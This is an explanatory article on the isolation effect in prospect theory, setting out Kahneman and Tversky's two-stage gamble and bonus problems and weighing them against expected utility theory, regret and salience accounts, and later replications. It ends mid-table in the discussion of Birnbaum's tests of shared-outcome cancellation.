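# The isolation effect in prospect theory: ignoring what options share

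## What is the isolation effect, and what did the 1979 experiments find?

The isolation effect is people's tendency, when choosing between risky options, to ignore what the options have in common and compare only what differs. The same options can often be divided into common and distinctive parts in more than one way, so describing them differently can reverse people's preferences. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the effect in *Prospect Theory* (1979) and illustrated it with a two-stage game. In the first stage, the player has a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of going on to the second. The second stage offers either 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000 pounds, and the player must choose between the two before the game starts.

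Of the 141 people who answered this question, 78% picked the 3,000. Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages shows that they were choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky offered 95 people that choice in a single step, 65% picked the 4,000. They proposed that people ignore the first stage of the game because it is the same for both options, and decide as if they had already reached the second.

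The idea that people disregard shared features came from Tversky's earlier work, a 1972 theory of choice called elimination by aspects. In that theory, which Kohli and Jedidi (2015) summarize, a person treats each option as a set of aspects. The person picks one aspect at a time, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it, until only one option remains. If two apartments both have a balcony, picking that aspect eliminates neither, so it doesn't help the person choose between them. Ignoring shared features is harmless when there is only one way to describe what two options share, but with gambles there are often several.

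(Psychologists also use the name "isolation effect" for an unrelated finding about memory, the von Restorff effect, which Kamp, Lenhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Von Restorff Effect in Free Recall, Recognition, and Source Memory*, describe as better recall of the items that stand out in a sequence.)

### Expected utility theory and the certainty effect

Kahneman and Tversky's experiments tested expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The theory covers choices between prospects, which are gambles described by their outcomes and probabilities. In their notation, (4,000, .80) is an 80% chance of 4,000 and otherwise nothing, and (3,000) is 3,000 for certain. Someone who follows the theory gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it is worth to them. They multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, add up the results, and choose the prospect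 with the highest total. Each outcome includes everything the person would own after the gamble, including what they already had.

One of expected utility theory's rules is the independence axiom, which Kahneman and Tversky call the substitution axiom. A preference between two prospects should not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third prospect. If you prefer B to A, you should also prefer a 25% chance of B to a 25% chance of A, because the remaining 75% is the same in both cases.

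Two of the 1979 questions test this rule. Problem 3 offered a choice between (4,000, .80) and a sure 3,000, and 80% of 95 respondents took the sure amount. Problem 4 was the one-step choice already described, between (4,000, .20) and (3,000, .25), and 65% of 95 respondents took the chance of 4,000. Problem 4 divides every probability in Problem 3 by four, so each option is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the matching option in Problem 3. A person who obeys the independence axiom will therefore choose the same way in both.

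The contradiction also shows up in the arithmetic. Write u for utility and set u(0) = 0. Taking the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 implies

u(3,000) > .80 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > 4/5.

Taking the 4,000 option in Problem 4 implies

.20 × u(4,000) > .25 × u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < 4/5.

No set of utilities satisfies both lines, whatever a person's attitude to risk. More than half of the respondents violated expected utility theory in their own choices, so the conflict is not only between the two majorities.

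Kahneman and Tversky attributed the result to the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to certain outcomes over merely probable ones. Cutting a chance of winning from 100% to 25% reduces an option's appeal more than cutting it from 80% to 20%, although both cuts divide the chance by four. The French economist Maurice Allais had published the first examples of this kind in 1953.

### Changing how the probabilities are laid out

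In Problem 10, the two-stage game, one option gives a .25 × .80 = .20 chance of winning 4,000 and the other gives a .25 × 1.0 = .25 chance of winning 3,000. These are the same chances as in Problem 4, but people's answers resemble those to Problem 3. The certainty effect therefore returns even though neither option guarantees a win.

| Problem | Overall chance of 4,000 | Overall chance of 3,000 | Respondents | Took the 4,000 option | Took the 3,000 option |
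|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one step) | 80% | 100% | 95 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 (one step) | 20% | 25% | 95 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 (two stages) | 20% | 25% | 141 | 22% | 78% |

The requirement to choose in advance matters because respondents still faced a 75% risk of getting nothing when they chose, exactly as in Problem 4. If they could have waited until they had survived the first stage, they would have faced Problem 3 itself, and taking the sure 3,000 would have been no surprise.

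Kahneman and Tversky drew the two versions as decision trees, with squares for the person's decisions and circles for chance events. The tree for Problem 4 starts with a square, where the person chooses between two gambles, each drawn as a circle. One gives a one-in-five chance of 4,000 and the other a one-in-four chance of 3,000, with nothing otherwise. The tree for Problem 10 starts with a circle, which leads to nothing three times in four and to a square one time in four. At that square, the person chooses between 3,000 for certain and another circle, which gives a four-in-five chance of 4,000. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the same chance of winning each amount in both trees. The difference is that the decision in the Problem 10 tree comes after the first chance event, where one of the options is certain.

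The move also ties the two options together, since both now depend on the same first stage. Over 100 plays of the game, on average, the player gets nothing with either choice in 75, wins with either choice in 20, and wins only with the 3,000 option in the remaining 5. The 3,000 option therefore pays whenever the 4,000 option does. It lacks this advantage in Problem 4, the one-step version, where Kahneman and Tversky treat the two options as independent draws. In 100 such draws, on average, both would win in 5, only the 3,000 option in 20, only the 4,000 option in 15, and neither in 60. Under expected utility theory this difference should not matter, since the person will hold only one of the options and each option's own probabilities are unchanged. The reversal is therefore evidence against the assumption that people choose between prospects solely by the probabilities of the final results,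 which is more basic than any particular utility scale.

Some choices outside the laboratory resemble Problem 10, and others resemble Problem 4. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a person who puts money into a business venture. If the venture fails, the investor loses the capital. If it succeeds, the investor receives either a fixed return agreed in advance or a percentage of the earnings. If the chance of success is 25%, the fixed return is 3,000 and the percentage offers an 80% chance of 4,000, the choice matches Problem 10. The fixed return is certain only if the venture succeeds, but Kahneman and Tversky expected this conditional certainty to make it more attractive than a separate risky venture with the same overall odds. They later called this the pseudocertainty effect. An investor comparing two unrelated ventures would probably see the choice in the form of Problem 4.

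Kahneman and Tversky made a similar guess about insurance. People should prefer a policy that fully covers theft but not fire to one that covers every kind of loss but pays out only some of the time, even when both leave the same chance of an uncovered loss. The 1979 paper doesn't test either prediction.

### Changing how the outcomes are laid out

The shared part can also be a sum of money. In Problem 11, respondents imagined that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and then chose between a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a sure 500. Of 70 people, 84% took the sure 500. In Problem 12, a different group of 68 people imagined receiving 2,000, and then chose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. In this group, 69% took the gamble.

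Adding the bonus to each option shows that the two groups faced the same decision:

- The sure option leaves a person 1,500 better off in both problems, as 1,000 + 500 or as 2,000 − 500.
- The gamble leaves a person with an even chance of being 2,000 or 1,000 better off in both problems. In Problem 11 the bonus of 1,000 either grows by 1,000 or stays as it is, and in Problem 12 the bonus of 2,000 either stays as it is or shrinks by 1,000.

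Support for the sure 1,500 nevertheless fell from 84% in Problem 11 to 31% in Problem 12. The bonus was the same for both options within each problem, and respondents apparently ignored it when comparing them. That left a choice between gains in Problem 11 and a choice between losses in Problem 12. People generally avoided risk when choosing between gains and sought it when choosing between losses. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the amounts in Problem 3 into losses, for instance, 92% of 95 respondents preferred an 80% risk of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

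Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Prospect Theory*, an earlier draft of the same paper, had already tested whether the size of the bonus could explain the choices, since people who have just received 2,000 may feel freer to gamble than people who have received 1,000. They swapped the two bonuses, so that the larger one came with the gains and the smaller one with the losses, and the pattern of choices stayed the same. Changing the bonus by 1,000 had little or no effect by itself, but moving 1,000 from the options into the bonus had a large effect because it turned gains into losses. The draft does not include the two-stage game, and it calls the bonus result the "reference effect". The published version first brought the two findings together under one name, as two cases of people discarding what the options share.

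Kahneman and Tversky concluded from the neglected bonus that people attach value to changes in wealth rather than to their total wealth, and they called this conclusion the cornerstone of their theory. In expected utility theory, a total wealth of 100,000 has the same utility whether a person had 95,000 or 105,000 the day before. If people judged outcomes that way, they would have taken the bonus into account, and Problems 11 and 12 would have produced the same answers. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) repeated the point with a $20 bet on a coin toss, which people normally think of as a possible gain or loss of $20 rather than as a choice between two levels of total wealth.

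This claim goes somewhat further than two questions about a bonus can support. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) conceded that people do not always think in gains and losses, because a question can also lead them to think in totals. Few people will accept an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. But if they first estimate their total wealth, and then compare keeping it with an even chance of having $150 more or $100 less, they slightly prefer the gamble. Kahneman based this on informal experiments, and noted that nobody had studied such choices systematically. He added that people face the overwhelming majority of decisions as gains and losses, so the claim still covers most cases.

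### Who answered, and what the answers can show

The respondents were students and university faculty, most of them in Israel, and every question was hypothetical. They anonymously answered booklets of at most 12 problems, after reading that there was no correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky varied the order of the problems and switched which option appeared on the left, so neither order nor position is likely to explain the results. The sums were meant to matter to respondents. The sure amount in the two-stage game was 3,000 pounds, about the median monthly take-home income of a family in Israel. That was roughly $360 at the 1977 draft's exchange rate of about 12 US cents to the pound.

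Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that hypothetical questions were a weakness, but defended them as the least bad method because field data are too crude to measure people's probabilities and utilities, and laboratory gambles for real money tended to involve small stakes and long runs of near-identical bets. They assumed that people often know how they would act and have no reason to hide it. That is plausible for the two-stage game, where respondents only had to picture a lottery, but less so for the bonus problems, because an imaginary 2,000 is probably easier to ignore than 2,000 in hand.

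The comparisons are also better evidence about groups than about individuals. Different people answered Problems 11 and 12, so no respondent contradicted themselves. At least 46 of the 141 people who answered Problem 10 cannot have answered Problem 4, and Kahneman and Tversky do not report how many of the others switched. Still, the gaps of 43 percentage points between Problems 4 and 10 and 53 between Problems 11 and 12 are far too large to attribute to chance.

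Kahneman and Tversky published only a selection of their problems. They wrote that they had seen each effect in several problems with other amounts and probabilities. They also wrote that some of the problems, which they did not identify, had produced essentially the same pattern among students and faculty in Stockholm and Michigan.

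## Why can ignoring a shared part reverse a choice?

Prospect theory explains the reversals by dividing a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, people simplify the options, often by discarding the parts the options share. In the evaluation phase, they value each simplified option and choose the one with the highest value. They give special weight to certainty and treat gains differently from losses, so their choice can depend on what they discarded during editing.

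### The editing phase

Kahneman and Tversky describe six editing operations:

- Coding: people count each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is usually what they already own.
- Combination: they add up the probabilities of identical outcomes, so two separate 25% chances of 200 become a 50% chance of 200.
- Segregation: they set aside any amount they are certain to get. An 80% chance of 300 and otherwise 200 becomes a sure 200 plus an 80% chance of 100 more.
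- Cancellation: they discard components that all the options share.
- Simplification: they round numbers and ignore very unlikely outcomes, so a 49% chance of 101 becomes an even chance of 100.
- Detection of dominance: they reject an option that is plainly worse than another in some respect and better in none.

Cancellation can remove a shared stage, as in the two-stage game, or a shared sum of money, as in the bonus problems. It can also remove an outcome that has the same probability in every option. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a choice between

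(200, .20; 100, .50; −50, .30) and (200, .20; 150, .50; −100, .30).

Both prospects include a 20% chance of 200. Discarding it leaves a choice between (100, .50; −50, .30) and (150, .50; −100, .30).

People can ignore a shared part only if they notice it. In Problem 4, the one-step choice, one option pays nothing 80% of the time and the other pays nothing 75% of the time, so both include a 75% chance of getting nothing. Anyone who set that shared chance aside would be left with Problem 3, and would presumably take the 3,000. Most respondents took the 4,000 option, so they probably did not see the overlap. In the two-stage game, the same 75% chance is a separate first stage, which makes it hard to miss.

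### The evaluation phase

For a prospect with up to two outcomes other than zero, the basic value equation is

V(x, p; y, q) = w(p) × v(x) + w(q) × v(y).

Here v is the value function, which measures gains and losses from the reference point. It flattens out in both directions, so the step from 100 to 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The decision weight w(p) is the impact that a probability p has on the choice. If a prospect guarantees at least some amount y, with a chance p of a larger amount x, people value the guaranteed part separately:

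V = v(y) + w(p) × [v(x) − v(y)].

Decision weights change most sharply near certainty and impossibility. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with an example from Zeckhauser about a person forced to play Russian roulette. Most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, although either purchase lowers the probability of death by 1/6.

The 1979 paper gave the shapes of these functions but no formulas. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied formulas and estimated them from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles and sure amounts. With their median estimates,

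v(x) = x^.88 for gains, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^.88 for losses,

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = .61 for gains and .69 for losses.

These students were Americans considering sums of up to $400, so the figures below illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to the Israeli answers. The currency doesn't matter, because with this value function only the ratio between two amounts affects the choice.

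### The numbers for the two-stage game

A person prefers the 4,000 option when w(chance of 4,000) × v(4,000) is greater than w(chance of 3,000) × v(3,000). This happens when w(chance of 4,000)/w(chance of 3,000) is greater than v(3,000)/v(4,000), which is .75^.88, or about .78.

| What the person evaluates | Weight on 4,000 | Weight on 3,000 | Ratio of weights | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
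| Problem 3, or Problem 10 with the first stage cancelled | w(.80) = .61 | w(1) = 1 | .61 | 3,000 |
| Problem 4, or Problem 10 with the stages multiplied | w(.20) = .26 | w(.25) = .29 | .90 | 4,000 |

The chance of winning 4,000 is four fifths of the chance of winning 3,000 in both rows, but the ratio of the decision weights rises from .61 to .90. Kahneman and Tversky call this property subproportionality: for a fixed ratio between two probabilities, the ratio of their decision weights is closer to 1 when the probabilities are low. The value ratio of .78 lies between the two weight ratios, so cancelling the first stage reverses the choice.

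The size of the margin depends on the estimates. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2026) analyzed the same gambles using estimates that Wu and González published in 1996. With those estimates, raising the chance of winning 3,000 in Problem 4 from 25% to 27% is enough to make the 3,000 option more attractive, and the reversal disappears. With the 1992 medians, the chance would have to rise to about 33%.

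### The numbers for the bonus problems

Once people discard the bonus, Problem 11 is a choice between a sure 500 and a 50% chance of 1,000. The value of 500 is .5^.88, or .54, times the value of 1,000. The decision weight of a 50% chance is .42 for gains, so the sure 500 is worth more than the gamble.

Problem 12 is the same choice with losses. A sure loss of 500 is .54 times as bad as a sure loss of 1,000, while an even chance of losing 1,000 is .45 times as bad, so the gamble is the better option. The multiplier of 2.25 for losses applies to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice.

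People who added the bonus to each option would instead compare a sure 1,500 with a sure 1,000 plus an even chance of 1,000 more. The sure 1,500 has a value of 624, and the gamble has a value of 437 + .42 × (803 − 437), or about 591. They would therefore choose the sure 1,500 in both problems, without a reversal.

### When cancelling makes no difference

Under expected utility theory, a shared stage never changes the ranking. If the first stage gives a chance q of reaching the second, the expected utility of each option is

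q × (expected utility of its second stage) + (1 − q) × u(0).

The last term is the same for both options, and q multiplies the value of each second stage equally. The option with the better second stage therefore remains better for any q above zero. A shared outcome with a shared probability also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

That second kind of cancellation is also harmless in the 1979 value equation, which adds up the outcomes, but not always in the 1992 version, where an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. In Kahneman and Tversky's example with the shared 200, the outcome with a 50% chance gets a weight of .27 if the 200 stays in and .42 if it is removed. The first prospect has the higher value either way, but with other amounts the difference in weight could decide the choice.

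A shared cash bonus is different because it changes the wealth at which people evaluate the gamble. Under expected utility, the bonus doesn't affect the choice if utility is linear, because it adds the same amount to both options. It also doesn't affect the choice if utility is exponential, u(x) = −e^(−ax), because a bonus b multiplies every utility by the same number, e^(−ab). With other utility functions, ignoring the bonus can lead to a different choice. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their total wealth, and they own nothing else. They would take a sure 500 over a 50% chance of 1,200, since 22.4 is more than 17.3. With a bonus of 2,000, they should take the gamble, since its expected utility is 50.6 and the sure option's is 50.

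A person whose utility curve flattens steadily as wealth grows would take the sure option in both problems, whether or not they ignored the bonus, so expected utility with such a curve cannot produce the 1979 bonus result. The reversal needs both cancellation and an evaluation that favors caution for gains and risk for losses. Either the value function or the probability weights can provide that evaluation. With the 1992 value function and undistorted probabilities, the sure amount counts for .54 and the gamble for .50, which favors the sure gain and the risky loss. With the 1992 weights and a linear value function, the sure amount counts for .50 and the gamble for .42 with gains and .45 with losses, which favors the same choices.

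Within prospect theory, the two-stage reversal requires both cancellation and non-linear decision weights. If decision weights equalled probabilities, their ratio would be .80 in both rows of the table, and no value function could produce different choices.

### The order of editing

The calculations depend on people canceling the first stage before they multiply the probabilities. If they multiplied first, no separate stage would be left to cancel, and most should take the 4,000 option. Kahneman and Tversky give no rule for which operation happens first. They assume people perform each operation whenever they can, but acknowledge that one operation can allow or prevent another.

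Kahneman and Tversky give an example that involves rounding. One prospect offers a 20% chance of 500 and a 49% chance of 101. The other offers a 15% chance of 500 and a 51% chance of 99. If people round the smaller prize in each to a 50% chance of 100, the first prospect looks at least as good in every respect, and they can choose it without further thought. Its advantage is less obvious before rounding, because the second prospect offers a higher chance of its smaller prize.

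Kahneman and Tversky left a detailed study of the problem to others and discussed only choices whose edited form seemed clear. They wrote that nobody had investigated how people reduce compound prospects, such as the two-stage game, to simpler ones. The theory therefore explains the answers to Problem 10 if we assume that people cancel the shared part, but its own rules do not predict that they will.

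In the 1992 revision of prospect theory, the isolation effect still depends on a step outside the formulas. Tversky and Kahneman renamed the first phase "framing" and said that no formal theory of it was available. Their new weights made it unnecessary to assume that people first reject dominated options, an assumption some authors had criticized. They still listed the elimination of common components among the shortcuts people use, but thought such shortcuts hard to formalize because their use depends on the wording of the problem, the method of asking and the context. When applied to the overall probabilities in Problem 10, the 1992 formulas give the 4,000 option a value of 386 and the 3,000 option 334, but most respondents chose the 3,000 option.

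### Evaluating one stage at a time

People might also evaluate the two-stage game without ignoring anything. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, separates two assumptions about compound gambles. The first is reduction: people multiply the probabilities and care only about the overall chances. *Using eye tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries* describes the second, compound independence, as evaluating the last stage first, replacing it with its certainty equivalent (the sure amount people find equally attractive), and then evaluating the stage before it. Together with continuity, the two assumptions imply expected utility theory, so anyone who violates that theory must break at least one of them. Segal thought the evidence showed that people often break reduction but seem to satisfy compound independence.

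With the 1992 estimates, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about as much as a sure 2,270. A person who works backwards therefore sees the two-stage game as a choice between a 25% chance of 2,270 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and chooses the 3,000. The first stage is still part of the calculation, but it cannot change the ranking because it gives both options the same 25% chance.

Segal's account and cancellation predict the same choice in Problem 10, so the 1979 result cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when a person compares a two-stage gamble with its one-step equivalent. In Segal's account, working backwards gives the two-stage route to 4,000 a value of 261, against 386 for a single 20% chance of 4,000, so it predicts that people will prefer the single draw. Cancellation doesn't imply this preference, because the two gambles have no first stage in common. Segal's account also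 covers only stages of chance, so it doesn't explain why people would leave a sure bonus out of their calculations.

### Regret and salience

Another explanation is that people anticipate regret. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell suggested that people will give up some money to avoid learning that another choice would have been better. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a similar theory in the same year. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue describe the theory as having two components. One is a utility function for outcomes, and the other is a function for the difference between the utility a person gets and the utility the other option would have given them.

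This can explain the two-stage reversal because the options in Problem 10 depend on the same first stage, while those in Problem 4 are independent draws. Suppose a person measures the difference between the two payoffs in thousands and squares it, so that a difference of 3,000 matters nine times as much as a difference of 1,000. In 100 plays of the two-stage game, the 4,000 option comes out 1,000 ahead in 20 plays and 3,000 behind in 5, on average. That gives 20 × 1 = 20 points in its favor and 5 × 9 = 45 against, so the person takes the 3,000 option. With independent draws, the 4,000 option comes out 1,000 ahead in 5 plays, 4,000 ahead in 15 and 3,000 behind in 20, on average. That gives 5 × 1 + 15 × 16 = 245 points in its favor and 20 × 9 = 180 against, so the person takes the 4,000 option.

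In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman tested whether regret could explain the reversal. They modified the problems so that the winning events overlapped in the same way in the one-step and two-stage versions, giving both equal opportunities for regret. Regret theory then predicts the same choice in both versions. They found the effect just as strong, though they gave no percentages.

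Their other reply used a new pair of bonus problems. They asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200, and 72% took the sure gain. Another 128 people imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200, and 64% gambled. Both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $500 or $300, so the possible regrets were the same and cannot explain why the answers differ.

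In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman reported evidence against regret as an explanation of the certainty effect. They asked 156 money managers to choose between $25,000 for certain and a gamble on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. In a second question, both options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and the other payoffs stayed the same. According to regret theory, people compare the options case by case, so a case in which both pay the same should not affect the choice. Yet 53% of the managers chose the sure $25,000 in the first question and the gamble in the second.

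This result also shows that people don't always cancel what options share, since managers who had cancelled the shared case would have answered both questions the same way. A sure $25,000 probably doesn't look like three separate payments of $25,000, so they may not have noticed the overlap.

Salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012, also compares options case by case. It assumes people give extra weight to cases where the payoffs contrast sharply. The sharpest contrast in the two-stage game is 3,000 against nothing, which favors the 3,000 option, while with independent draws it is 4,000 against nothing, which favors the 4,000 option. Salience theory therefore predicts the two-stage reversal without assuming cancellation, but like regret theory it predicts that the reversal will disappear when the winning events overlap in the same way in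 both versions. Tversky and Kahneman's modified problems are evidence against both explanations. Salience theory can explain the bonus result only if people first leave out the bonus, because the total amounts are the same in both problems.

### The cost of complexity

Recent models suggest that people dislike gambles that are complicated to evaluate. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, value a gamble P as its expected utility minus a cost that depends only on its probabilities:

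V(P) = Σ P(x) × u(x) − c(P).

Only gambles carry this cost, not sure amounts, which can explain the certainty effect. If utility equals the amount of money, the sure option in Problem 3 is worth 3,000 and the gamble is worth 3,200 minus the cost, so any cost above 200 makes the sure option better. In Problem 4 both options are gambles with similar costs, and before those costs the 4,000 option has the higher expected value, 800 compared with 750.

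However, the model does not explain the two-stage reversal, because Dong and Mononen assume that people reduce compound gambles to a single stage. Problems 4 and 10 then contain the same gambles with the same costs and should produce the same choice. The model could predict a difference only if the cost depended on how the question presents the stages. Complexity also fails to explain the bonus problems, because a cost on gambles favors the sure option for losses as well as gains, but most respondents gambled in Problem 12.

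## Has the effect held up in later experiments?

In later experiments, people again chose differently between the one-step and two-stage gambles, and between the two bonus problems. There is less support for the idea that people ignore whatever the options share. When real money is at stake, a shared risk sometimes changes how much risk people take, and changing an outcome that two gambles share can change which one people prefer.

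### The 19-country replication

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The money was again hypothetical. They scaled the amounts so that the original 3,000 pounds became roughly a month's household income in each country, or $6,000 in the United States. Everyone answered every question online, in random order.

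Item 4 in their survey is the one-step choice (Problem 4 in the 1979 paper), and item 11 is the two-stage game (Problem 10). In all 19 countries, fewer people chose the 4,000 option in the two-stage game than in the one-step choice. The size of this difference did not vary significantly between countries.

However, the replication did not reproduce the 1979 majority for the 4,000 option in the one-step choice. Support for that option fell from 65% to 51%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Most people still chose the 3,000 option in the two-stage game. The replication therefore confirms that the two-stage version moves people towards the 3,000 option, but not that it reverses a clear majority. The shift is still enough to contradict the view that only the overall chances matter. An even split is also unsurprising under prospect theory, since some estimates of its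 decision weights give the 4,000 option only a slight advantage in Problem 4.

About a quarter of the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people small fees to answer surveys. Ruggeri and colleagues report that this group's answers to items 4 and 11 went against the predictions of prospect theory. That means most of them took the 3,000 option on item 4. It would also mean that most took the 4,000 option on item 11, so the isolation effect would have been reversed. This is hard to reconcile with the American results, where 210 of the 243 participants came from Prolific and the effect still went in the usual direction. The paper also doesn't list the isolation effect among the comparisons that failed in the Prolific group.

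The results of the bonus problems held up better. Most people again chose the sure amount when the question described gains and the gamble when it described losses. This difference appeared in every country, although its size varied.

The effect was smaller than in 1979 in 77% of the measurements, each of which covered one question in one country. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the move from printed booklets to the internet and the chance that the small original samples may have led to overestimates. A third of their participants had heard of loss aversion, but this made little difference to their answers. The gaps in the 1979 isolation problems therefore probably overestimate the typical effect.

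### Choosing before or after a shared risk

Hypothetical answers can't show whether people would ignore a shared risk that might cost them real money. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, studied this with real payments. They also separated the assumptions that connect Problem 3, the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, to Problem 4, where both chances are four times smaller. There are four:

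- Separability: a person who has survived a first stage chooses as if it had never existed.
- Timing independence: a person who must choose before the first stage makes the same choice as they would after surviving it.
- Frame independence: a person who plans what to do at the second stage makes the same choice as someone picking between two complete two-stage gambles.
- Reduction, which Segal also discussed: only the overall chances matter to the person.

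Anyone who chooses differently in Problems 3 and 4 must break at least one of the four. Someone who obeys just the first two will choose the same way in the two-stage game as in Problem 3. If people ignore the shared stage, it should not matter whether they choose before or after it.

In the 1998 experiment, people took more risk when they chose before the shared risk than when they chose after surviving it, which violates timing independence. Yet neither group differed significantly from people who faced no shared risk, and later researchers cite the experiment as support for the isolation effect because of this second result. The difference between the two groups suggests that at least some people did not ignore the shared risk completely, or that surviving it changed how they felt about the choice.

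Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, had 40 students at the University of York bid to play three versions of the same gamble. In one set, players had a 30% chance of reaching a second stage, which offered either £4 for certain or an 80% chance of £12. The average bid was £4.51 when players could wait to choose until reaching the second stage, but £2.42 when they had to commit in advance. The average bid for the one-step equivalent was £3.92. Two other sets of gambles produced the same pattern.

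These bids show that people disliked committing themselves in advance, but not that committing changed their choices. As Hey and Paradiso point out, a person can prefer one version and still pick the same option in both. The amounts also look unreliable. The better option in the example pays £2.88 on average, so a mean bid of £4.51 suggests that many students overbid.

In *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, Hopfensitz and van Winden (2008) found the reverse of the 1998 pattern. They gave students at the University of Amsterdam €15 each to divide between two projects. The safe project returned whatever they put in, and the risky one returned either 2.5 times the investment or nothing, with equal probability. Some students also faced a one-in-three risk of losing everything, however they divided the money.

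Students without the shared risk put an average of 52% of their money into the risky project. Those who invested before learning the outcome of the shared risk, as in the two-stage game, put in 66%. The share who invested everything was 5% in the first group and 23% in the second. Students who invested after surviving the shared risk put in 61%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

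| Comparison | Cubitt and colleagues (1998) | Hopfensitz and van Winden (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing before the shared risk, compared with no shared risk | No significant difference | More risk-taking |
| Choosing after surviving it, compared with no shared risk | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choosing before it, compared with choosing after it | More risk-taking | No significant difference |

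The two experiments conflict less than they appear to in the table. In both, people who chose before the shared risk took the most risk, which is what prospect theory predicts if they don't fully ignore the shared risk. The experiments differ in which comparisons were statistically significant, but each Amsterdam group had only 37 to 48 students, so the 61% could easily have occurred with or without a real effect. The type of decision may also matter. Someone who gives the shared risk a little thought might invest another €2 but still pick the same option when there are only two.

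Hopfensitz and van Winden also asked the students about their emotions. Students who still faced the shared risk reported more hope than students with no such risk, and more hopeful students invested more. Hope might explain part of the increase, although the experiment didn't manipulate it directly.

The evidence is clearer for people who have already survived the shared risk. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) offered 377 people in Nottingham a single real choice between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The other two first had to survive a 75% risk of getting nothing from the task, which they did by picking squares on a screen. One of these groups picked one square from a set of eight with six losing squares, and the other picked six squares from a set of eight with one losing square.

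| Group | Number who made the choice | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 | 56% |
| Survived one pick | 50 | 48% |
| Survived six picks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are not significant. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a change of 10 or 15 percentage points, but probably not a large one. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 54% of the same participants took the risky option when the alternative was certain, and 88% did when both chances were a fifth as large, which is the usual pattern. If survivors had still been counting the earlier risk and had shifted towards the gamble by a similar amount, the experiment would have detected it. Only four of the 144 people who made the real choice mentioned the past when they explained their decision.

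People therefore seem to ignore a shared risk once it has been resolved, but not always before then. The isolation effect concerns risks that are still unresolved, so the Nottingham result supports it only indirectly.

Averages can also hide differences between people. In *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), Nebout and Dubois gave the same participants several versions of these choices to test whether they followed three rules: sticking to their plans, ignoring risks that were already past, and caring only about overall chances. More than a quarter obeyed the independence axiom in one-step choices but broke two of these three rules, presumably because their violations offset each other. A person can answer Problems 3 and 4 consistently and still respond differently when the same gambles come in stages. The size of the probabilities and prizes affected which rules people broke, which may help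 explain why experiments with different gambles disagree.

The options' winning events also overlap differently in the one-step and two-stage versions. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) varied how the payoffs of two gambles lined up in choices like Problems 3 and 4, and found that people's choices depended on this as well as on distorted probabilities. Overlap, rather than cancellation, could therefore explain some of the difference in choices between the two versions. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since Tversky and Kahneman found the effect just as strong when they kept the overlap constant.

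### Do people cancel shared outcomes?

If people cancel shared outcomes as well as shared stages, changing the value of a shared outcome should not affect their choice. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum tested this prediction in a series of experiments, and it repeatedly failed.

One possible defense is that participants in Birnbaum's earlier experiments hadn't noticed what the gambles shared. In *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008) therefore tried to make the overlap obvious. Johnson and Longbottom designed the new displays and expected them to overturn Birnbaum's earlier results. In one experiment, 408 undergraduates chose one urn from each of several pairs, and each urn held 20 tickets printed with prizes. The screen listed every ticket and put the shared ones in a separate column, so participants could have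 ignored them and compared the rest.

The table shows what happened when only the value of the shared tickets changed. The two urns had 16 tickets in common in the first row and 17 in the second.

| Tickets that differed (safer urn / riskier urn) | Chose the riskier urn: low shared prize | Middle shared prize | High shared prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at $40 / two at $98 and two at $2 | 45% (shared prize $2) | 43% ($40) | 55% ($98) |
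| Three at $50 / two at $100 and one at $7 | 73% (shared prize $7) | 50% ($50) | 78% ($100) |

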